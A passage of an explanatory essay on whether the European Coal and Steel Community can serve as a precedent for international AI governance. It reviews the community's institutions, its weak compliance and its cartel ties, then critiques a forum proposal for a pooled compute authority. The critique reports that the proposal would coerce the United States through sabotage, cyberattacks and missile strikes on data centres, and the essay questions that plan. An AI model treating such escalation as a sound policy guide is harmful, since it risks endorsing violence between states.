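# Regional integration as a precedent for international agreements on AI

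## What a regional precedent is and why it is raised for AI

Regional integration is the process by which neighbouring states set up common rules and institutions and give up some freedom to act alone. Its best-known product is the European Union, which grew out of the much narrower European Coal and Steel Community of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Ministers founded the Community by signing the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951 (European Commission, *Founding treaty of EU’s predecessor turns 75*, 2026). France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870, and the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed the Community in May 1950, only five years after the third ended.

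Could states that distrust each other, above all the United States and China, build a common institution for AI in the same way? The comparison is attractive because coal and steel were important to both the economy and the military, as AI is now, and because France feared what Germany might do with its mines and mills. The six states dealt with that fear by managing the industry together rather than holding down German output or trusting German promises. Sceptics answer that the six had help and motives that today's AI powers lack.

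### The vocabulary of integration

A *supranational* body makes decisions that bind its member states even when some of them disagree. The High Authority, the executive of the coal and steel community, was such a body, and *How cooperation on coal and steel paved the way for the EU* (Liboreiro, 2022) credits the community's six founders with introducing the idea. In an *intergovernmental* body, the governments keep the decision, usually by consensus or veto. An example is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which the literature review *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) calls "strictly intergovernmental", with governments as its only members. A veto protects a government from having to comply with decisions it opposes, but it protects that government's rivals too, which is a serious defect in an institution whose members joined because they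 distrust each other.

*Pooling* means placing a resource or power that each state held separately under joint management. In November 2026, delegates at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs, to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such pools would only add to what their members have. The coal and steel community also took away part of each government's power over its own mines and mills, and governments agree to that much less readily.

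*Compute*, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems, is the obvious resource to pool. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of world AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Even if EU members pooled all their compute, they would have only a fifteenth as much as the United States. The Forum nevertheless thinks that "AI bridge powers" could build competitive models by combining compute, talent and data. Its bridge powers overlap with the states more often called *middle powers*, meaning states other than the United States and China with substantial AI resources, such as France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

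*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, instead defines frontier models as ones that could have capabilities severe enough to threaten public safety. Under either definition, the systems that count as frontier change over time. What counted as steel did not change in the decade after 1952, but this year's frontier system will soon be an ordinary product, so an institution for frontier AI would have to keep redefining what it governs.

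*Spillover* is the claim that integration in one sector creates pressure to integrate others. The legal scholar Christian Djeffal gives the usual sequence in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018). The coal and steel community integrated resources and technology, the European Economic Community then integrated national markets, and political and social integration followed, leading to the European Union. For AI, the hope would be that a small joint body, perhaps one that only tests models, leads to integration on larger matters. Scholars still dispute whether spillover drove integration in Europe.

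### What governments had agreed by December 2026

There were three attempts at common rules for frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September a group of leaders issued a joint text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The first signatories came from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United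 Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the text as a call for binding safety measures. That is a fair description of its aim, but the signatories made no binding commitments themselves.

France then held its own meeting on 9 November, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This time companies signed alongside governments. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and faster sharing of warnings, and developers promised mechanisms to shut their models down. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, among them France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*,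 gives six states and ten companies. Neither account includes China, Google, Meta or the United States as signatories, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. On a permanent institution they went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Two weeks later, at the Bridgetown summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who cannot impose a framework himself, urged member states to develop a multilateral one for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested that they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security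 Council to build on two existing UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

All three efforts fall well short of integration as defined above, since no government gave up any freedom to act. The United States and China, which have some 90% of the world's AI compute, have acted separately. President Trump gathered technology executives in September to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Xi Jinping put forward his own governance principles in Shanghai, as an opinion piece in Common Dreams describes. A coal and steel community for AI would therefore be several steps beyond where governments are now.

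### How often writers make the comparison

Most people who want a precedent look to nuclear weapons. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English that draw explicitly on nuclear history to advise on AI, and found 43. Some cover the first years of atomic science, others deterrence and strategy, international institutions, or safety rules inside a single country. The dominant model in the works on institutions is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs *safeguards*, the accounting and inspection that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

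The coal and steel community comes up far less. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI institutions, all made by 2023. They also covered 35 existing institutions that writers commonly invoke as models and 24 more that they thought writers had neglected. The coal and steel community is in neither group. CERN is included, and it is the European institution whose name has caught on most as a slogan. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a "CERN for AI", and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, responded with a detailed plan. But CERN is a laboratory, and unlike the coal and steel community, it did not require its members to hand over an industry.

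Officials have used the coal and steel comparison too, though loosely. Djeffal recalls that speakers at the EU's first "Digital Day" in 2017 often said digital technology could bring countries together as coal and steel had done after the war. A year later, 25 European states signed a short declaration on cooperation in AI, and Djeffal argued that coal and steel "might prove to be a better metaphor" for AI than nuclear technology. He reasoned that coal goes into steel much as data goes into AI systems, and that steel, like AI, can become almost anything, whether a sword or a ploughshare.

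The second reason has held up better than the first. Writers who want to control an input to AI now mostly choose compute because chips, unlike data, are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Djeffal's example also doesn't match the question about rivals, because the 25 signatories of 2018 were EU members and a close neighbour, Norway. They had shared institutions for decades and didn't need a scheme to make enemies trust each other.

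Still, for anyone who wants rivals to manage AI together, the coal and steel community is a better precedent than the nuclear record, because it shows rivals reaching an agreement. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. States would have surrendered atomic technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In 1951, France and West Germany accepted joint control of an industry that had armed them against each other.

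### Three uses of a precedent

People may cite a precedent as proof that something is possible, as a design to copy, or as evidence of what causes success. They often shift from one use to another, though each requires a very different standard of proof.

The easiest thing for a precedent to show is that something is possible. A single counterexample refutes the claim that great rivals never share control of a strategic industry, provided the parties really were rivals when they signed and really did give up control. The example need not resemble AI in other ways. Even a failed plan can help show what is possible. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the Baruch Plan, which came to nothing, widened the range of ideas that people can take seriously for AI. An institution that ran for fifty years should widen it more. But the fact that six neighbours once shared control does not show that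 two superpowers are likely to.

A writer who wants to copy the design has more to show, because each part of the old institution has to do the same job on the new material. The debate about an "IAEA for AI" illustrates how this can fail. Inspectors can account for uranium, but software is spread widely and changes fast. Chips are a closer match to uranium, yet Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, concede that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect. They also point out that once a developer releases a model's trained weights (the numbers that make up the finished system), the risk spreads in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.

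Another problem is that new institutions can take too long to develop. Maas and Villalobos repeat the observation that the IAEA took decades to acquire its powers. States founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took on a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it did not gain much stronger verification rights until 1997. Forty years is too long for a technology that changes every few months. Maas and Villalobos also caution that people who model new bodies on decades-old organisations tend to underestimate how much world politics has changed since. States now prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties, so even a sound design for a new body could fail to find states willing to found it.

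Claims about causes are the hardest to support and matter most for policy. The argument is that the coal and steel community succeeded because of some condition that AI powers also meet, so an AI institution could succeed too. To support it, a writer has to show that the condition made the difference, by finding cases where it was absent and seeing what happened. This is hard to do with historical evidence, and Hatz repeats the standard cautions that a single case is a sample of one and that nobody can rerun the past with one thing changed.

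Comparing cases is the best available substitute. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the failed Baruch Plan with the more successful Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. They conclude that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in keeping the weapons from spreading. They infer that AI powers will not reach a similar agreement until they share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. This is plausible, but with only two cases it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Much else changed in the twenty years between them, and the treaty required far less of the superpowers than the plan had.

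Regional integration gives researchers more to compare, because several groups of states have tried it, with different designs and very different results. Hatz's defence of the nuclear analogy applies here too. She argues that a mismatch can be instructive, because it is useful to know why a policy that worked once would fail for AI. But a sceptic who says that AI cannot have an equivalent of the European Coal and Steel Community, because the conditions of 1950 are missing, is also making a claim about causes and has to show that those conditions were necessary.

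## The European Coal and Steel Community, 1950 to 2002

### Control of the Ruhr before 1950

The coal and steel community replaced an earlier scheme in which the victors of the Second World War controlled German industry but accepted no controls on their own industries. Britain, France and the United States occupied western Germany, limited its steel output and dismantled some of its plants. Their main worry was the Ruhr, the mining and steel region that had supplied Germany's armies. In April 1949, the three powers and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (the Benelux countries) set up an International Authority for the Ruhr. The Luxembourg archive CVCE has published their agreement as *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949).

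The Ruhr Authority decided how much of the region's coal, coke and steel Germany could use and the minimum it had to export. It could order Germany to change tariffs, transport rates and trade practices that kept foreign buyers out, and it could examine company records and question witnesses. It had no such powers over French mines in Lorraine or British mines in Wales. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had three votes each on its council, and the Benelux countries had one each. Most decisions needed eight of the 15 votes. But the occupation authorities cast Germany's votes until they judged that a German government had taken on its duties under the agreement, and Germany had no vote on whether it was in default.

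The arrangement was unlikely to last. The occupying powers could end it at any time after consulting the other signatories, and Alter and Steinberg (2007) write in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* that by 1949 the United States clearly wanted a sovereign Germany largely free of outside control. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was trying to recover sovereignty by winning the Allies' trust. In November 1949 he reached the Petersberg Agreement with them, which gave Germany full membership of the Ruhr Authority and limited further dismantling to military production. According to Piodi (2010), in *From the Schuman Declaration to the birth of the ECSC*, a history from the European Parliament's archives, this alarmed France because coal and steel were at the centre of its reconstruction plan, which Jean Monnet ran. French mills needed coking coal from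 the Ruhr, all of which German mills had used in 1947.

The Americans wanted France to solve the problem. On 30 October 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, wrote to Schuman and argued that legal controls on Germany would not be enough unless Germans themselves wanted to belong to western Europe (Acheson, 1949, *Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman*). He warned that if the Allies delayed, they might soon face more dangerous leaders in Germany, or a Germany aligned with the Soviet Union. "Now is the time for French initiative and leadership", he wrote, adding that the United States could help but could not take the lead.

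### The Schuman Declaration

Monnet described the French predicament in a memorandum of 3 May 1950, which American diplomats summarised in a cable nine days later (Acheson (1950), *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*). At the time, the Allies capped German steel output at about 11 million tons a year, and Monnet expected Germany to ask for capacity of 14 million. He thought France would resist but would have to give way when the United States insisted. After that, he expected German dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), French tariffs in response, and a return of the pre-war cartels. He proposed instead a new international authority that would give French and German industry the same starting point.

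The Allies were due to meet in London on 10 May to discuss German production, and Piodi writes that Schuman did not know what position to take. Monnet's plan gave him one, and the French cabinet approved it on the morning of 9 May after a very short discussion. Nobody had consulted the steel industry. Schuman announced the plan the same day.

*Declaration by Robert Schuman* (Schuman, 1950) proposed to put all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority whose decisions would bind both countries and any others that joined. It said this would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". But the plan did not limit arms production. According to Acheson's cable, a senior member of Monnet's group told the Americans that if France had to produce more arms, the pool would help it do so efficiently. He also thought that once the French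 stopped fearing German aggression, they would have no reason to oppose German rearmament. The community is therefore a precedent for rivals sharing control of an industry with military uses, but not for rivals agreeing to restrict those uses.

Adenauer accepted at once. The plan offered to replace foreign control of the Ruhr with a body in which Germany had real influence and whose rules also applied to France. Italy and the Benelux countries joined the talks. CVCE's *Memorandum from the French Government to the British Government* (1950) records that France invited Britain on 25 May. Britain refused because it could not accept the limits on national sovereignty, and the others went ahead without it. Schuman had already told a British journalist that the talks would continue even if only two countries took part.

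The United States heavily influenced the negotiations, though it had no seat at them. Monnet wanted the Ruhr's steel companies to give up their coal mines, and he needed the American High Commissioner in Germany, John McCloy, to help overcome German resistance. Diplomatic papers in the US State Department's *Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification* show that American officials also worked to get the treaty finished and ratified in 1951.

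France kept its existing rights over German industry until the new body was ready. Five days before ministers signed the Treaty of Paris, the British Cabinet memorandum *Allied Control of German Heavy Industry* (1951) reported that France would propose talks after the signing on how the new institutions would fit with the Ruhr Authority and the other Allied controls. *Agreement for the establishment of an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, gives 10 February 1953 as the date the Ruhr agreement ended. The common market in coal opened the same day.

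### The institutions and their powers

The Treaty of Paris, published by CVCE as *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), has 100 articles. It was to run for fifty years and has no clause allowing a member to leave. The six states pooled the power to regulate coal and steel but left the mines and mills with their owners.

The High Authority had nine members serving six-year terms, with no more than two from any country. The governments jointly chose eight of them, and those eight elected the ninth. Members could not take instructions from any government, and they could not hold any interest in coal or steel while in office or for three years afterwards. They decided by majority. A *decision* of the High Authority was binding in every detail, a *recommendation* set a binding aim but left the means open, and an *opinion* was not binding.

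Monnet had wanted the High Authority to be highly independent. The Dutch and their neighbours feared that France and Germany would dominate it, and they insisted on a Council of Ministers with one minister from each state. The High Authority needed the Council's agreement for the most important measures. Article 28, in CVCE's English text, required "an absolute majority of the representatives of the member States", including a state that accounted for "at least twenty percent of the total value" of the community's coal and steel output. With six members, this meant four votes, including at least one from France or West Germany, the only states that produced that much. A proposal could also pass on a three-to-three split if the High Authority maintained it after a second reading and both France and West Germany voted for it.

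The rule gave the two large states extra weight without giving either a veto. Neither Germany nor France could block a proposal that the other and three smaller states supported, but together they could block any proposal. In 1956 the members lowered the threshold from twenty percent to one sixth because the Saar, a coal and steel region under French control, was returning to Germany. The lower figure presumably ensured that France would still count as a large producer without the Saar. The amendment, available in the United Nations' *Treaty instituting the European Coal and Steel Community* (1965), took effect in October 1958, shortly before the rule's most important test.

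National parliaments could choose the Assembly's 78 members from their own ranks. The Assembly could force the entire High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote that included a majority of all members. It could do this only when debating the High Authority's annual report, so it could punish past conduct but not block decisions in advance.

The Court of Justice had seven judges. Governments and the Council could ask it to annul the High Authority's measures, and companies could do the same in more limited circumstances, so a steelmaker could sue an international executive without its government's help. The judges could replace the High Authority's reading of the economic facts with their own only where someone alleged that the Authority had abused its powers or clearly misinterpreted the treaty.

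The High Authority also had its own income, so it did not depend on yearly contributions from governments. It taxed coal and steel production directly, at up to 1% of average value, and needed a two-thirds vote of the Council to go higher. According to Piodi, the rate was 0.3% in January 1953, rose to 0.9% by July of that year, and fell to 0.45% by January 1956. The High Authority could also borrow against this revenue. In April 1954 the United States lent it $100 million at 3.875% interest, and it used the money to finance investment in the industry.

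The High Authority had extensive powers over coal and steel companies. Companies had to publish their prices and could not charge buyers more because of their nationality. The High Authority could set maximum prices, and minimum prices in a crisis, after consulting the Council but without needing its consent. Article 65 banned agreements between companies to fix prices, restrict output or divide markets. Article 66 made most mergers subject to the High Authority's approval and let it break up those that went ahead unlawfully. The High Authority could also ask companies for their investment plans in advance, and if a plan depended on illegal subsidies, the company could finance it only from its own funds.

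The High Authority had more emergency power in a shortage than in a glut. In a serious shortage, the Council had to agree unanimously on how to share out coal and steel, and if it failed, the High Authority divided the supply among the states itself. In a glut, the High Authority could set production quotas only with the Council's agreement, so disagreement between governments left it unable to act. Alter and Steinberg explain that Monnet drafted the treaty with scarcity in mind, but the big crises that followed were all gluts.

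### A quota decision from proposal to fine

If demand for steel collapsed, the High Authority could set production quotas for individual companies. It first had to conclude that there was a "manifest crisis" and that indirect measures, such as working with governments to influence consumption, would not be enough. It then had to consult a committee of producers, workers, consumers and dealers, and get the Council's agreement under Article 28. Once the Council agreed, the High Authority had to consult the companies before giving each a quota, and publish its reasons. The quotas applied to the companies directly, so no national parliament had to pass a law.

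Suppose a steelworks with a quota of 100,000 tons produces 120,000. The High Authority's inspectors, who have the same rights in each country as that country's own tax officials, find the extra steel in the company's records. The High Authority must give the company a chance to be heard before imposing any penalty, and may then fine it up to the value of the extra 20,000 tons. The company can appeal the fine to the Court and challenge the quota decision in the same appeal, but it must comply in the meantime unless the Court orders otherwise.

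If the company does not pay, the High Authority sends its decision to the country concerned. The authorities there may check only that the document is authentic. They then collect the money through their ordinary legal procedures, and only the Court can suspend the collection. The quotas are easier to end than to begin, because if the High Authority proposes ending them, only a unanimous Council can keep them in force.

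The treaty gave the High Authority much less power over a disobedient government. It could declare that a state had broken its obligations and set a deadline for compliance, and the state could appeal to the Court. The High Authority then needed the approval of two-thirds of the Council to withhold money it owed the state or to let the other members retaliate. If these measures failed, it could only refer the matter back to the Council.

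### How far governments followed the treaty

The High Authority held its first meeting in Luxembourg on 10 August 1952, with Monnet as president. The common market opened for coal, iron ore and scrap on 10 February 1953, for ordinary steel on 1 May 1953 and for special steels on 1 August 1954. Piodi thinks keeping to the treaty's timetable was probably the first High Authority's greatest achievement. Alter and Steinberg are less impressed, because the tariffs and quotas that governments abolished were not protecting these markets at the time. The barriers that mattered were cheap state loans, tax breaks, price controls and rail charges that favoured local producers, and most of these survived.

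Alter and Steinberg compare the treaty with what the members did over fifty years and conclude that the community was "mainly a paper tiger". The French government continued to control domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty. Italy had won the right to protect its steel industry for five years, but kept protecting it after that. Italian steel output grew from 3 million tons in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961. Germany helped its producers through tax credits and easy loans.

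Companies ignored the rules too. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most were not keeping to their published prices. It responded by allowing deviations of up to 2.5%, known as the "Monnet margin", but the Court struck this down after French and Italian opponents challenged it. Alter and Steinberg conclude that the High Authority was the only party really held to the rules.

They attribute the failure mainly to a lack of demand for the institution. Coking coal from the Ruhr, France's chief economic reason for the plan, mattered less once shipping became cheaper and American coal became plentiful. German steelmakers were in no position to dominate Europe. Each government wanted to protect jobs and build up its own industry, and none had much interest in real competition. The treaty also gave the High Authority little power over the exchange rates, national regulations and state lending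 that distorted trade most.

"Paper tiger" is still slightly too harsh. The Court heard 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963, so companies and governments evidently thought it worth suing. Some of them got results, though slowly. Dutch coal producers challenged a German bonus for miners in 1956, the Court ruled it illegal in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964 because of the ruling.

### The coal crisis of 1958 and 1959

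In 1958 Europe began to have more coal than it could sell. The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, which would have let it set production quotas. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg supported the plan, but France, West Germany and Italy opposed it and had rejected it for good by mid-May 1959. Three votes were one short of the majority required by Article 28, and the plan could not pass under the rule for ties because both large producers opposed it. The three opponents agreed to aid for Belgium but held that governments, not a supranational body, should deal with the crisis.

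Alter and Steinberg call this "in some ways" the community's death knell. The governments did not break the treaty in this case, however, because they had designed the Council so that France and Germany could jointly refuse, as they did. The High Authority could bind an outvoted member, but it could not act against France and Germany together, even though their rivalry was the reason for creating it. The episode shows that a formally supranational body can still depend on its largest members' consent when a decision is expensive for them.

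### Old cartels in a new institution

Monnet had promised that the community would be the opposite of a cartel. His group wrote in a memorandum, which the Americans translated in Acheson's cable, that cartels fix prices and divide markets in secret to keep profits high. The group said the new body would instead expand production under public scrutiny and would use such methods only during a transition.

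The historian Kaiser, in *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration*, finds much more continuity than that. European steelmakers formed their first international cartel, for rails, in 1884, and ran an International Steel Cartel between the wars. Former cartel staff later worked for the High Authority. Tony Rollman, its director for steel, had worked for the secretariat of the International Steel Cartel in the 1930s. Hermann Dehnen, its director for coal, had worked for the German coal cartel from 1933 to 1945. Steel producers also dominated the consultative committee, to which the High Authority in effect handed some decisions, such as how to distribute research money.

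In 1953 the steelmakers formed a cartel to set export prices, and Monnet concluded that the treaty did not seem to forbid it. By 1958 the High Authority had dealt with 104 merger cases, 46 of them German, and had prohibited none. Ruhr companies that had been broken up at the insistence of Monnet and the Americans were merging again. In 1966 the High Authority tolerated a plainly illegal steel cartel inside the community. France had just ended a six-month boycott of Council meetings, and the High Authority did not dare to start another dispute.

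The High Authority was somewhat tougher on coal than on steel. Piodi reports that the Ruhr's central coal-selling organisation was abolished in February 1956, and that the High Authority later ordered France to dismantle its central coal-buying body. But Kaiser's evidence on steel is strong, and it points to a problem for any regulator of a specialised industry. The High Authority needed people who understood steel, and nearly all of them had learned the business in companies or cartels. An AI authority would face the same difficulty because it would have to recruit from a few frontier companies.

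### Steel quotas and the end of the community

The High Authority merged with the executive of the European Economic Community in 1967, and the resulting European Commission took over its powers. A world steel crisis began in 1974, and within a year steel prices inside the community fell by 40% and export prices by 50%. The Commission first tried voluntary limits and minimum prices, and fined about twenty companies in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules. At the start of the 1980s the Council declared a manifest crisis, and the Commission used the most drastic power it had inherited, imposing compulsory quotas on about 80% of steel products. Germany had opposed this but gave way in return for a promise to phase out state aid.

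Governments accepted in the 1980s what they had refused in 1959 partly because, as Alter and Steinberg point out, they had by then spent years on expensive national remedies that did not work. They agreed that Europe had to close steelworks permanently, and they were glad to let officials in Brussels take the blame. Foreign governments were also treating the community as a single trading partner in disputes over dumping. The treaty's fixed term also helped, since governments could grant exceptional powers knowing that these would expire. This may be useful to anyone designing an AI agreement, because a government that would refuse a permanent authority might accept a temporary one.

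Even then compliance was poor. Governments kept rescuing their own companies, and an economist cited by Alter and Steinberg credits changes in the market, not the Commission, with ending the cheating on prices. Kaiser notes that quotas and import limits were old cartel methods, now imposed by a public authority. The interventions mostly ended in 1986. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, governments that had come to favour free markets refused to repeat them. In 1991 the Commission announced that the coal and steel community would end on schedule, and in 2002 the treaty expired with little public notice. The European Community's general rules already covered most of what the coal and steel community had done.

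### Reconciliation and a template

Historians who defend the community do not usually claim that it managed coal and steel well. John Gillingham, quoted by Alter and Steinberg, judged its economic impact "slight". But he credited the Schuman Plan with ending "the competitive bids for heavy industry domination" that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe, and with leading to the partnership between France and Germany. On this view, the main benefit came from the agreement itself. France no longer had to hold Germany down, and Germany regained equal status by accepting limits that its neighbours also accepted. Alter and Steinberg agree that this reassurance remained politically important, but say that many other factors shaped postwar German policy.

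This is a good reply to the charge that the community achieved nothing, but it is hard to know how much of the reconciliation to credit to it. Industrial cooperation alone had not been enough before. Kaiser describes how the Luxembourg steelmaker Emile Mayrisch, a founder of the International Steel Cartel, worked for friendship between France and Germany in the 1920s, and how the British government later hoped in vain that cartels would moderate Nazi foreign policy. After 1945 Western Europe had supranational institutions, but it also had American troops, American money and a common fear of the Soviet Union. Scholars disagree about which of these did most to bring about integration.

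France wanted the community to prevent Germany from depriving French industry of coal or dominating European steel. Germany did not try to do either, so it is unknown whether the High Authority could have stopped it. The case is therefore weak evidence that an agreement between rivals would hold if one of them later saw a large advantage in breaking it, which is the main fear about AI powers.

The treaty's influence on later institutions is easier to document. Negotiators used it as a template for the European Economic Community's treaty in 1957. They took over its Council, Court and Assembly, and modelled the Commission on the High Authority. They also kept the procedure by which national courts refer questions of community law to the Court, which became very important to the European Union's development.

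But the governments made the new executive, the Commission, weaker than the High Authority. The High Authority could, with the Council's support, withhold money from a state that broke the rules, while the Commission could only ask the court to declare that the state had failed in its obligations. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority's failures may have helped make this next step possible, because they gave governments less reason to fear another supranational executive. Governments had seen that the Council could control one, and that officials would look away when members did not want them to intervene.

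## A compute authority modelled on the coal and steel community

Djeffal used coal and steel as a metaphor for AI in 2018 but did not design an institution. Probably the most detailed attempt to design one is the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy of 2026. One person posted it on an online forum as a summary of a longer, unfinished report, and says they are unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. But it gives the organs of the 1951 treaty specific tasks in governing AI, so readers can assess whether those organs could carry them out.

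The author thinks that AI able to do most economically valuable work could arrive before 2030, and that the first state to have it might gain a lead nobody could close. The author doesn't think inspection treaties would prevent this, because states cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme of about 40,000 people. Western intelligence didn't grasp the programme's size until defectors described it. Even honest states would feel pressure to hand their economies and armies over to AI, since those that kept humans in charge would fall behind. The author therefore wants to end the race by pooling the compute it depends on.

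### How the compute organisation would work

Members would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, with authority over most of the chips that train and run frontier AI. It would track chips from the factory to approved sites and gradually gather them in one or a few monitored places, starting with today's largest training centres. Nobody could do AI research using more than a certain amount of compute anywhere else. The organisation would monitor everything that passed between AI systems and the outside world, and members would share the technologies those systems invented.

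The 1951 treaty created no comparable concentration, because the High Authority regulated mines and mills without taking them over. The new body would hold what it regulated, so the proposal would let it use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The High Authority needed no such limit, because its powers over steel prices could not be used to seize power.

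The proposed executive is modelled on the coal and steel community's High Authority. Governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, a council of governments would restrain it, and a parliament could dismiss it. The author chose this model for speed, and credits the community with rapidly integrating key industries in countries that had just been at war. This claim fits the community's timetable better than its results, since governments largely ignored the High Authority on subsidies and overruled it in the coal crisis. An executive with the same powers would have the same weakness unless it had more to bargain with.

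The compute organisation's clearest improvement on the coal and steel community would be its power to penalise members that broke the rules. The High Authority could do little against a disobedient government, but a body that held most of the chips could withhold access its members badly wanted. An offending state would lose access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and in the most serious cases to compute in general, with heavier penalties needing the consent of more members. These penalties would work only while the offender cannot take control of the chips. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the first sites would presumably be there too, and the American government could shut the organisation's staff out of them.

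The author addresses this problem by giving member states powers of their own. A large enough minority of members could vote to pause AI development against the organisation's wishes. A minority could also shut down compute remotely. The author suggests a threshold of about 30% of members for this off-switch but would consider a much higher figure, possibly more than half. A low threshold would stop states from shielding a dangerous project by colluding or ignoring it, and it would give small states real influence.

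The power to vote a pause only partly resembles the Council of Ministers' power over the High Authority, which the author says it mirrors. A large enough minority in the Council could stop the High Authority from acting, but a minority that voted a pause could force everyone else to stop. When three of the six governments refused production quotas in 1959, the mines went on working. Under a 30% rule, any two of the six could have closed every mine in the community. The pause vote also undermines the author's scale of penalties, because requiring broad consent before the organisation cuts off a state's compute achieves little if 30% of the members can cut it off anyway by voting a pause.

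As the danger eased, states would regain control of a growing share of the chips and could use them to run the organisation's models for approved and monitored purposes. A quota, adjusted over time, would determine how much each state received, and the author wants it to reflect population and need rather than present ownership. The treaty's rule for serious shortages loosely resembled this quota, but the treaty's powers were all to lapse together rather than return to states gradually.

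Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and have more than 70% of its AI compute, so under the plan, a quota based on population alone would eliminate nearly all of their lead. No member of the coal and steel community faced a loss on that scale, and France, which proposed the community, expected to gain coal.

### Joining under threat

The author argues that the United States would join because it has more to lose by refusing than by joining, and that other states can help it see this. This approach draws heavily on *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on using strategic pressure to overcome the obstacles to agreements that benefit everyone.

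France and the United Kingdom would announce, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development outside a common framework they would treat as a threat to their security. They would also strengthen their nuclear forces so that a rival with advanced AI could not disable them. If a state ignored the warnings, the pressure would escalate from market restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage, and then to missile strikes on data centres. Members able to carry out such strikes would keep that option after the organisation was established, as a last check on a state that defected or on the organisation itself. The data centres would be in remote places so that a strike would kill few people, but the plan starts with existing centres, whose owners did not choose the sites for that purpose.

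The obvious objection is that a strike could start a nuclear war. The author replies that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without a nuclear response, that breaking the nuclear taboo would have severe consequences for any state, and that France could retaliate in kind. These are fair reasons to think that nuclear war would not follow automatically, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. The author says that most states reserve nuclear weapons for threats to their existence, and that falling behind in AI could be such a threat. If American leaders believed the second claim, they might well see an attack on their data centres as grounds for using nuclear weapons.

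The 1951 treaty contains nothing like this, and when Britain declined to join, the six founding states went ahead without it. The Schuman Plan did rest on force in one sense, because West Germany was still under Allied controls. But those controls followed from Germany's defeat in the war, and the plan offered to ease them. The United States, the most powerful state involved, was urging France on. Under the new plan it would be the target, and it is also the ally on which France and Britain rely.

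The author proposes a fallback if the great powers have not joined by the time AI does a large part of AI research. A US-led alliance of democracies would concentrate its own compute and talent, then pause while safety work catches up. This may be more realistic, but it drops the pooling between rivals that was the reason for turning to the coal and steel community.

### Article 28 with compute in place of coal

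The proposal does not specify whether large owners of compute would have extra weight in the council of governments. In the coal and steel community, Article 28 gave extra weight to large producers. The following illustration, which is not part of the proposal, applies that rule to compute and shows how much the rule relied on France and West Germany being roughly equal.

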